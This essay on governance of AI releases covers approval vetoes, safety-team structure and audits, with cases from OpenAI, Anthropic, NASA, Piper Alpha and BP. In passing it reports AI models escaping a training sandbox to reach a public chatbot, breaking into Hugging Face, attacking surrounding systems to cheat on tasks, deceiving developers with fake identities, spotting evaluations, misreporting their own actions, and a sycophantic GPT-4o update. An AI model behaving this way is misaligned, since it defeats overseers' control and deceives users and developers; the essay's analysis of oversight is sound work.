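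In the February version of its policy, Anthropic also dropped a commitment, implied by earlier versions, to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. A revision in April made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Its main argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful companies take the lead. Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning and had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still worry that the change makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The old commitment at least made it embarrassing to continue development. Under the new policy, executives decide whether to pause at the moment when pausing is most expensive.

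### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed general release of a model over a danger threshold only after an appropriate corporate governance body had found its safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave three internal councils as examples of such bodies but did not specify which would make the final decision. This flexibility may suit a large company with many products, but an engineer with an urgent objection needs to know which council to contact.

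Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, gave the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive assessments of the model and a recommendation on how to deploy it safely. Microsoft also committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. Microsoft's decision-makers are easier to identify than Google DeepMind's and somewhat separate from the product team. But a delegate who works for the person who wants to launch would not have that separation.

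### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. In early May OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its decision to release the update.

OpenAI's update had done well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, where the small share of users who received it seemed to like it, judging by usage figures. Some expert testers who tried it by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to set against the favourable results. The company had to choose between the testers' impression and the figures, and it decided to launch the update.

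The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It later said that the launch was the wrong decision and that in future it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

The usage figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. People tend to like flattery, so the fault that the testers had half noticed would raise the update's score in an A/B test. ChatGPT also already had a working model, so OpenAI would have lost little by holding the update for a couple of weeks to investigate. When D is small, even a vague worry can justify waiting.

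The Preparedness Framework's procedure for catastrophic risks also offered little protection here, because flattery was not one of the three capabilities the framework covered. OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that later turned out fine, so it is unclear how much foresight their unease about this one showed.

### Microsoft's test in India

A company can also bypass its approval procedure. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases of OpenAI's most powerful models. In June 2024 the New York Times reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's allegation that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model. It then acknowledged that it had run small tests in India that mixed results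 from an early version into Bing, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

OpenAI's directors were apparently no better informed. Keach Hagey later reported in the Wall Street Journal that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting and mentioned it.

The Indian test exposed a weakness in the procedure, though there is no public evidence that the test itself hurt anyone. Engineers commonly try a product on a small share of users before the official launch and may not think of this as a release, but the users in India were members of the public. Without a technical control, the safety board learns about a release only if somebody remembers to tell it. A firm can close this gap by defining a release as the first exposure to outside users, however few, and by building the approval into its software, so that nobody can send traffic to a new model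 until an authorised person has signed.

### Piper Alpha and the cost of waiting for permission

Stopping something that is already running is harder than delaying a launch, because the person who stops it causes an immediate and visible loss. In the best-known example, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 started a fire that killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil ashore through a pipeline connected to Piper Alpha's. Both kept producing after the first explosion, and the pressure in the line drove oil back towards the burning platform.

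Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, examined why the connected platforms kept pumping. Claymore's manager knew there was a serious fire on Piper, and one of his senior staff pressed him to shut down. He tried to maintain production while he contacted managers in Aberdeen, and Claymore kept pumping for about an hour. Cullen found no physical reason why the platforms could not have stopped sooner. He concluded that their managers were badly prepared for an emergency on a connected platform.

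It's uncertain how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved. A high-pressure gas pipeline from Tartan burst about 20 minutes after the first explosion and made the fire far worse, and nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time. Cullen still recommended that operators adopt procedures for shutting down production when it could worsen an emergency on a connected platform. He also recommended that companies select platform managers partly for their ability to command, and have them practise making emergency decisions.

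Giving managers the authority to stop may not be enough. They also have to know in advance which signs justify stopping, and expect their superiors to support them if the alarm turns out to be false. AI companies, like oil companies, can rehearse this with their night shifts.

OpenAI had a smaller test of this kind in September 2026, when a model in training that was supposed to work offline got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, but staff didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The delay may have had a technical cause, or staff may have needed time to understand the alert. Either way, fast automatic detection is much less useful if stopping the run takes hours.

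### Columbia and the burden of proof

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers tried several times to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not support the requests. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and the managers regarded foam strikes as a maintenance problem. On 1 February the damaged wing let in hot gas during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

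The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that engineers had to "prove that the situation was unsafe", when normally a programme must prove that it is safe. The engineers needed pictures to show the damage, but managers wanted proof that pictures were needed before requesting them. The programme was also under pressure to meet a tight schedule for building the International Space Station.

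When p is unknown, the burden of proof decides the outcome. The launch goes ahead if the objector must prove danger, but is delayed if the launch team must prove safety. The testers of GPT-4o, much like the engineers, had an impression of a fault but no measurement of it. In such cases a firm can at least require whoever wants to proceed to pay for the missing test. NASA's managers could have asked for the photographs at very little cost compared with the possible loss.

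The investigators recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, approve every exception to them, decide which events counted as anomalies and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer and made named engineers responsible for particular technical fields. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon replaced this arrangement. By 2006, the authority ran through the engineering management of NASA's field centres, with parallel lines for safety and for health. Engineers could still formally object to a programme manager's decision and take the objection higher, but they were closer to the programmes than the investigators had wanted.

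An early test came in June 2006, when NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam on another part of the tank could still break off. Griffin overruled them. Both men recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle were damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

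A launch with a small chance of disaster will usually go well, so the safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. Still, the process was much better than in 2003. The objection reached Griffin in writing, he took personal responsibility for overruling it, and the crew had a fallback. By then, though, the technical authority had a protected right to dissent but no power to stop the launch against the administrator's wishes. OpenAI's advisory group is in a similar position, except that the leadership it advises also chooses its members each year.

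### The pause and delay of Astra

OpenAI paused some of its own work in the summer of 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen security. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

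Later that month, Axios reported, the company's largest planned training run was on hold, along with many research jobs related to Astra or cybersecurity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue such work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, the reverse of what the Columbia engineers had faced.

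OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's case for resuming the large run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra the first model at the Critical level and judged that the safeguards were now sufficient for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra (*Safety overview*, 2026). In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older model, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

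This is good evidence that a leading AI company will sometimes accept a real delay, but weaker evidence that its written rules caused the delay. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it let work continue where the new controls were in place. That may well have complied with the rule, but OpenAI was interpreting its own rule while preparing to rewrite it. OpenAI did not say in its August announcement or its September account who ordered the pause or whether the advisory group recommended it. The break-in had also just embarrassed the company publicly, which may have given it other reasons to pause.

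The delay did not settle whether Astra was safe. Later in September, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the findings hard to interpret, but they clearly conflict with the reassuring results of OpenAI's own tests.

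The same week, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authority and telling users truthfully what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. Unlike the testers' unease about GPT-4o, the safety objection stopped the release. Jain's team had measurements this time, and OpenAI had already had several public incidents.

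Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that no private company should make such decisions, because commercial pressure may push the next one towards release. He wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. The worked example supports part of his argument, because it shows that even a well-run company will launch too readily if outsiders bear most of the harm. Even with a government check at release, the company would still make the decisions about training runs, internal use and late-night alarms, where much of the trouble at OpenAI began.

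### Vetoes used too rarely or too often

An internal veto can be effective even if nobody uses it. A product team that expects a refusal may fix its model first or never submit it, much as a British bank may withdraw a candidate whom it expects the regulators to reject. Disuse is nevertheless a common complaint about internal vetoes, and it may also reflect the safety officer's position. An officer who has worked with the product team for years, and whose promotion depends on the same executives, may find it easier to attach conditions than to refuse.

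The opposite complaint is that safety staff will block too many releases, because they are blamed for accidents and get no credit for successful launches. Under the earlier formula, a safety officer who bears 2% of the cost of delay and 20% of the cost of harm would block any release with more than a 0.2% chance of harm, a tenth of the firm's threshold. She would therefore block a release with a 1% chance of harm, even though the firm ought to make it. Excessive caution hurts users as well as profits. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work to defend computer systems against attack.

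Frequent or very costly stops also encourage people to avoid triggering them. Anthropic made this argument about its own former policy. Williams and Freund explain that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher danger threshold, because doing so would have required expensive safeguards or even a pause. A product team might similarly describe a new model as a minor update to avoid a stop. This is a serious objection to automatic stops, though it is weaker if someone other than the launch team decides whether a model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes that decision and also decides whether the procedure covers a model at all.

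Firms can reduce both kinds of error by letting supervisors order short stops and leaving longer ones to senior managers. Suppose switching off the bank's loan advice for a weekend costs $50,000, and leaving it on could cause $5 million of harm. Switching it off is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1%, so the call-centre supervisor should be free to do it on a suspicion. Keeping it off for a year would cost much more, so that decision should go to the head of retail banking, who can hear both sides. She should also approve any restart in writing. A mistaken stop then lasts one weekend, and the supervisor has less reason to hesitate.

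A board would learn more about whether release vetoes are working from a list of the launches that reviewers delayed or changed, the recommendations that executives rejected, and what happened to users afterwards than from a count of vetoes. If reviewers approve everything without conditions and problems keep appearing after launch, the veto is probably too weak. If reviewers often hold up releases and the extra tests almost never find anything, they are probably requiring too much testing.

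## Safety teams: their place, resources and standing

The hypothetical bank's risk officer worked outside the product team and noticed the problem with loan advice a week before launch, when all she could do was write a note. A tester inside the team might have noticed it earlier and fixed it in an afternoon, but would have worked for a product manager who was in a hurry. A firm that wants its safety staff to be both well informed and free to object has to consider where they sit, who decides their pay and how easily an executive can remove them.

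### Central teams and embedded specialists

A central safety team reports to a head of safety or risk and serves the whole firm. Its members see many products, so they may notice that two chatbots share a fault that neither product team thought serious. They can also disagree with a product manager without endangering their promotion. But they usually learn about a system from documents its builders wrote, and the builders can ignore the team's advice.

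An embedded specialist works inside one product team. She knows which tests her colleagues skipped and can often change the system herself. She may also be the only person on the team with her expertise, and the manager who assesses her work is also responsible for meeting the product deadline.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes how project teams can ignore a central governance team. RAI stands for responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The researchers followed a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt a responsible-AI process. They sat in on meetings and interviewed two champions from the central governance team and three data scientists from project teams. They found that the project teams' detachment and resistance were a bigger problem than any flaw in the tools. This is very little evidence,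 and it comes from a single organisation.

Many firms try to combine the two arrangements in a matrix, where a specialist reports to both the head of her business unit and a central head of safety. Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, argue that the two bosses seldom have equal authority. Usually one picks the specialist, sets her goals and judges her performance, while the reporting line to the other becomes little more than a way to share information.

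The mixed form therefore works only if the central function holds those powers. At the bank, a tester would spend her days with the chatbot team, but the chief risk officer would hire her, set her pay and decide on her promotion. The product manager could complain about her but couldn't hold back her career. The drawbacks are that the manager depends on work he doesn't control, and the tester's two bosses may want different things from her. A start-up with 20 employees probably can't use this arrangement.

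### BP and the argument that structure creates culture

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, thinks firms should improve their safety culture by changing practices first, because values tend to follow. After an accident, though, investigators often blame a poor safety culture, and the firm responds with a campaign to change attitudes. *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"* (Hopkins, 2018) defines culture as a group's shared practices, "the way we do things around here". Managers can hardly change employees' values directly, but they can change practices by altering who reports to whom, what the firm measures and whom it rewards. For example, values followed when governments made seat belts compulsory.

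Hopkins takes his example of a strong culture from the railways around Sydney, where trains had to run within three minutes of schedule. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, drivers faced sanctions for lateness, and many employees' only job was to keep trains on time. The inquiry into a fatal crash in 1999 found that this pressure had encouraged speeding, which was one of the causes. Hopkins argues that a firm can build a culture of safety the same way the railway built its culture of punctuality, through reporting lines, staff and data.

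Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the refinery's manager for process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks) had no reporting link to BP's corporate head of health and safety, according to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion a system designed for disaster*. Head office wrote safety standards but had no part in checking that the refinery met them. BP was still among the most decentralised of the large oil firms when its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in 2010. Its engineers answered to local line managers, who could weigh their advice against cost and production before any senior engineer had seen it.

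BP then adopted the mixed form. It put a manager from a new Safety and Operational Risk function on each business unit's management committee and gave these managers defined rights to intervene in operations. They reported to a more senior safety manager and, through a member of BP's executive committee, to the chief executive. One told Hopkins, unprompted, that "structure builds culture".

Monteiro and colleagues looked for the same mechanism at an unnamed oil and gas company, where they did fieldwork in 2016 and 2017. The company had placed each site's human resources manager under head office, but left each site's safety manager under the local boss. Staff who disliked one safety expert's advice sometimes asked another expert in a different department. The researchers describe three cases in detail:

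- Two production facilities each lost a backup pump from a safety system. One analysed the risk and paid for a temporary replacement. The other decided that the loss didn't count as a "change" under company rules, so it skipped the analysis and ran for almost two months until the regulator shut it down.
- A site allowed a crew to process gas-rich fluid without the flare that should have burned off the gas. The engineers who wrote the company's standard had no say over exceptions to it, and the site had approved three similar waivers in two months. Two hours after work began, a gas cloud caught fire and severely injured two operators.
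- Senior leaders asked a head-office expert to look for bad practices during maintenance. He found sites replacing bolts on pipes that were still under pressure, using a deficient procedure. The leaders stopped the work at once, despite costly delays.

The waiver case applies easily to AI. A product team that can exempt itself from a testing standard will find reasons to do so, and each release without an incident makes the next exemption look more normal.

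### Objections to Hopkins

The evidence for the broader claim is weaker. Monteiro and colleagues chose the company because its safety function was decentralised, and they had no centralised company to compare it with. One facility dealt properly with its missing pump and another didn't, though both had the same structure. The researchers accept that decentralised firms may operate safely and argue only that a lax decision somewhere becomes more likely. This is sensible, but we can't tell from three cases how much more likely it becomes.

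Leadership, rather than structure, may explain these results. In the third case, attentive leaders overcame a poor structure. Hopkins himself writes that a firm's structure reflects its leaders' priorities, and that regulators, public anger or the threat of prosecution often shape those priorities. BP reorganised after a disaster that nearly destroyed it. Its managers would surely have become more careful under any structure, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the new reporting lines and how much from fear. An AI company that copied BP's structure without a similar scare might benefit much less.

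*Manufacturing a worldview to fit safety*, a polemical blog post, criticises Hopkins for not declaring his structuralist method. The criticism is only partly fair, because he states his thesis and definitions openly. But a researcher who studies accidents by redrawing organisation charts will tend to blame them on organisational structure.

Centralisation also has drawbacks that accident reports rarely cover. Senior managers who must approve everything become overloaded and slow, which is a problem for a company that updates its models every few weeks. Hopkins's argument is a stronger case for having embedded specialists report to someone outside the product line than for sending every decision to head office.

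### Responsible-AI staff inside companies

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 responsible AI practitioners in late 2019. They worked at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Several organisations created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models that were being prepared for release.

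Unclear accountability was a common obstacle, and one interviewee described running into the question "Whose job is this?" Most interviewees also lacked good measures of what their work achieved, so they struggled to get credit for it in performance reviews. Their organisations tended to act only under pressure from the press or regulators, so some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if journalists found out. At a workshop on the early findings, participants recommended that people at several levels of a company have a veto.

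Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied AI ethics workers at technology companies and found that the companies had announced policies without changing what product teams did. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on charm and personal influence. They also bore the risk of annoying someone powerful, which could be especially high for staff from marginalised backgrounds. A company that depends on such people also loses much of its safety function when one of them resigns.

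*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account, reviewing 161 field studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of these reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Teams were severely understaffed, and some roles had little job security. Staff often had to fit their tests into schedules and budgets set by product teams, which left time only for shallow checks. Many staff described burnout.

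In the earlier studies, fairness testing was mostly informal work by a few enthusiasts. Since 2023, more practitioners have reported dedicated roles, routine tests and standard documentation. Deng and colleagues also cite work by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they thought companies were taking AI ethics more seriously.

Firms that want to spread safety work across product teams still face a shortage of expertise. In more than 120 of the studies, even people with responsible-AI duties often lacked the necessary training. Some ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked the ones that made the model look fair. An embedded specialist who does this gives the product team false comfort. A central team could at least train such specialists and check their work.

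Heavy reliance on interviews weakens this research. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who work on responsible AI have good reason to want more staff and influence, and their accounts can't establish that the neglected work would have prevented harm. The studies also focus more on fairness and transparency than on the catastrophic risks that worry the largest AI developers. Still, so many studies have found the same shortage of time and authority that a few disgruntled employees are unlikely to explain it.

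*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, examined how policies, published principles, leadership commitment and incentives were related to eight responsible practices. Organisations with published principles were much more likely to train their staff, though this may be because cautious companies do both. Individual managers also took small steps, such as protecting sensitive data, without any incentive, but it is harder for them to do something larger alone, such as delaying a launch.

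### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has created and dissolved several teams for long-term safety. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, which was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, so this was potentially worth more than a generous salary budget. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

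Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down requests.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's total later grew fivefold, the same amount would be 4% of it. OpenAI published no timetable for providing the computing power and named nobody accountable for a shortfall. A usable promise would have specified a fixed amount each quarter and required someone to report to the board on whether the team received it.

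OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team and reassigned its members. The team had advised on how well OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. A third team, Mission Alignment, began in September 2024 to promote the company's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left the company by mid-August.

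The Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them, was much more directly involved in releases. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead it. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and Scandinaro had moved to work on AI that improves itself.

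OpenAI denied this on 18 August, telling reporters that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), writing that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. But the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

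In both accounts, separate leaders handle separate risks, but the accounts differ over whether those leaders still belong to one team. That affects who has power over them. If Jain sets their goals and decides on their promotion, they have some protection from managers who want a launch. If they belong to the teams that build the models, Jain may be only their second boss, with less power over them than the first. TNW also reports that OpenAI moved safety back under research in July, so Jain may share a boss with the model builders.

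There is a reasonable case for splitting up safety work. As TNW points out, a central team can become the place where a company files its warnings, and experts on cyberattacks may do better next to the engineers who train the models. But a model's abilities can be dangerous in combination, so somebody has to consider them together. OpenAI slowed its next model in early August, after the reported reorganisation, but it had not said who made that decision, so outsiders couldn't tell how much influence the safety staff had kept.

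OpenAI also lost several senior safety staff that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left too, and one source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders, so the departures are not clear evidence of hostility to safety. But so many changes at once must have made it harder for employees to know whom to warn, and for new leaders to know what their predecessors had promised.

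### Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Other companies have also broken up central teams. In 2020, Microsoft had an ethics and society team of about 30 people, which helped product groups turn the company's AI principles into designs. A reorganisation in October 2022 left the team with about seven people, and most of the others moved elsewhere in the company. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023. It kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, but former members of the ethics and society team said product staff often couldn't tell how the rules applied to their work. Meta split up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of the members to its generative AI products.

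Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, by contrast, reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. These figures don't show how much say the team has over releases or whether it grew as fast as the rest of the company.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, but Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams, and they differ in whom they count, so outsiders can't reliably rank them by staffing.

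### Protecting safety leaders from removal

A safety leader who expects to lose her job for an unwelcome finding may soften it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, suggests borrowing a solution from American government. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on its securities. A president who wants an election-year boom therefore can't easily force the board to cut interest rates.

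Caputo would apply this to OpenAI's Preparedness team and its Safety Advisory Group, which advises leadership on releases. The board would ratify appointments, members would have protection against removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work even if the company stopped growing. His main concern is that the board, which is supposed to check the chief executive, learns about dangers from groups whose members the chief executive selects.

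Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, want safety staff to be able to halt a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it. They also want the company to answer every safety objection in writing. They base these proposals on three disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, where safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. They acknowledge that their cases show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often this happens.

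Caputo concedes that protected safety teams would slow decisions and use money that could go towards useful products. American courts have increasingly rejected independent agencies because they limit the president's control. Caputo replies that independence is easier to justify inside an AI company, because its profits can conflict with the public's safety, whereas a president is at least supposed to serve the public.

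Protecting safety leaders can also weaken accountability, since a leader who blocks harmless releases or tests poorly should face consequences. European data protection law partly addresses this problem. A company may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management, for doing the job. It can still act against incompetence, although it may be hard to prove which reason was the real one. But the data protection officer mostly advises and monitors. Giving similar protection to someone who can stop a release would be a bigger step, and the board would need a way to overrule that person.

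Protecting individuals would not have prevented most of what happened at OpenAI, because the company usually dissolved a team and gave its members other work. Scandinaro moved to a new subject after about five months. A rule against dismissal would also have to cover reassigning people, abolishing a post, and cutting its staff or computing power. Executives could also keep a protected leader in her post but stop inviting her to meetings.

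A more modest rule would require executives to get the board's approval before removing or reassigning the head of safety or breaking up her team. Directors would hear from her privately before deciding. The chief executive could still win approval, but he would have to justify the change to directors who had already heard her view.

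## Independent checks: risk functions, internal audit and outside auditors

A head of safety who is hard to remove may still be wrong. The hypothetical bank's model team believed it had tested the chatbot thoroughly, and better job protection would not have changed that. Someone outside the team had to notice that the tests hardly covered debt. Banks and most large listed companies organise such checks through the three lines model, which regulators began to promote widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

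### Three lines in an AI company

The first line consists of the researchers, engineers and product managers who build and release AI systems. They test the systems, build the safeguards and manage the risks that their own work creates. They report through their managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist.

Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line. They supply expertise that the first line lacks, such as how to interpret a new law or set a threshold, and they challenge risk work that looks weak. Their head, usually a chief risk officer, reports both to the chief executive and directly to the board's risk committee. Many technical safety researchers build and test models themselves and don't regard risk management as their job, so a company that wants them in the second line has to tell them.

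The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee, so they need someone inside the company who does not work for those executives. Large technology companies already have internal auditors, but they have mostly focused on risks to the business itself. Smaller AI developers have often had no internal auditors.

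Suppose an AI company wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its testers ask 500 questions in English, and the model refuses nearly all of them. They don't test other languages, where the model's safeguards are weaker. A risk manager in the second line could catch this by comparing the test plan with a list of known ways to get around safeguards. But if she sees only the final report, which gives a refusal rate and doesn't mention languages, she may well miss it.

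An internal auditor would check the same tests against what the company has promised. Suppose the company's policy is to test for realistic misuse. He asks for the evidence, compares the test questions with a sample of real use, and finds that a third of the real conversations are in languages the tests don't cover. He reports the gap to the audit committee, names the executive who has to close it, and returns a few months later to see whether she has. He also asks why the risk manager missed the gap and learns that nobody sends her test plans, so the company can correct that procedure as well as the test.

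### What internal auditors examine

The outside checks that AI companies commission today mostly concern their models. The research organisation METR tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for deception and the security firm Irregular for hacking ability. Companies also obtain standard security certificates. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that independent checks cover a company's governance, organisational controls or compliance with its own safety framework.

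They sort possible audits into three levels. At the model level, auditors examine whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves, and whether its filters still block harmful answers when someone tries to get round them. A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, such as who can copy it, whether the logs record what they should, and whether staff can contain an incident. At the governance level, auditors examine who may approve a release, how staff escalate concerns, and who can override a safeguard.

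A model evaluation would not have revealed some of the failures at OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft tried out an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, which was a failure of the approval procedure. A governance auditor might have found it by comparing the board's approvals with a record of which models had reached users. In another case, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a training run after an alert. A system-level audit could check for such delays, for example with an unannounced drill.

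Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but Gomez and colleagues expect their findings to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round safeguards. These audits also need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but an auditor may confirm that every required signature is in place and miss that the decision rested on a poor test. Combining audits at different levels reduces this risk but costs the most.

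Audits are also hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company audited annually would release about three between audits. They consider quarterly audits, rapid reviews after a change, and continuous automated checks. More frequent audits take more of developers' and safety staff's time, which is a reason to check fast-changing safeguards often and committee structures less often.

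Staff auditors know the systems and can see secret material with less risk of a leak, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is more independent but needs access to material that the company may not want to share. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which the company's chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access their task requires.

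Nobody has tested these design proposals in AI companies, and the evidence from other industries is modest. In a study of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but perceived risk may fall simply because an auditor has visited.

### Shared blame and duplicated work

Critics of the three lines model object that making several people responsible for a risk leaves nobody responsible for it. Suppose each line catches 80% of faults. If the lines work independently, only 0.8% of faults get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the second and third lines only reread the first line's report, they can't find anything the report omits, and 20% of faults still get through.

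Each line may also check less carefully because it trusts the others. If each then catches only half the faults, 12.5% get past all three. This is still better than one careful line working alone, but much worse than the 0.8% the board expects. This is a reason to give each line its own source of information, as in the example of the auditor who looked at real conversations.

The objection is weaker if one named executive is still accountable for the outcome, whoever approved the tests. The risk officer and the auditor are then accountable only for the quality of their checks. The executive's accountability weakens if a clean audit can be used as a defence.

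The complaint about duplicated work is also fair. A product team may have to explain the same safeguard to a risk manager, an internal auditor and an outside evaluator in one month. This wastes time on minor risks, for which the lines should share records, but some duplication is worth the money when a risk could kill thousands of people.

Critics also say that risk staff may lack the skill to challenge the engineers, or may work so closely with the business that they adopt its attitudes, and that auditors often arrive too late. The three lines model is popular, but there are no good studies of whether adopting it reduces risk. Researchers have studied some of its parts, and the best evidence comes from American banks.

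### Two studies of bank risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They went through company filings from 1994 to 2009 and built an index of the strength of each bank's risk function from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or equivalent
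- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
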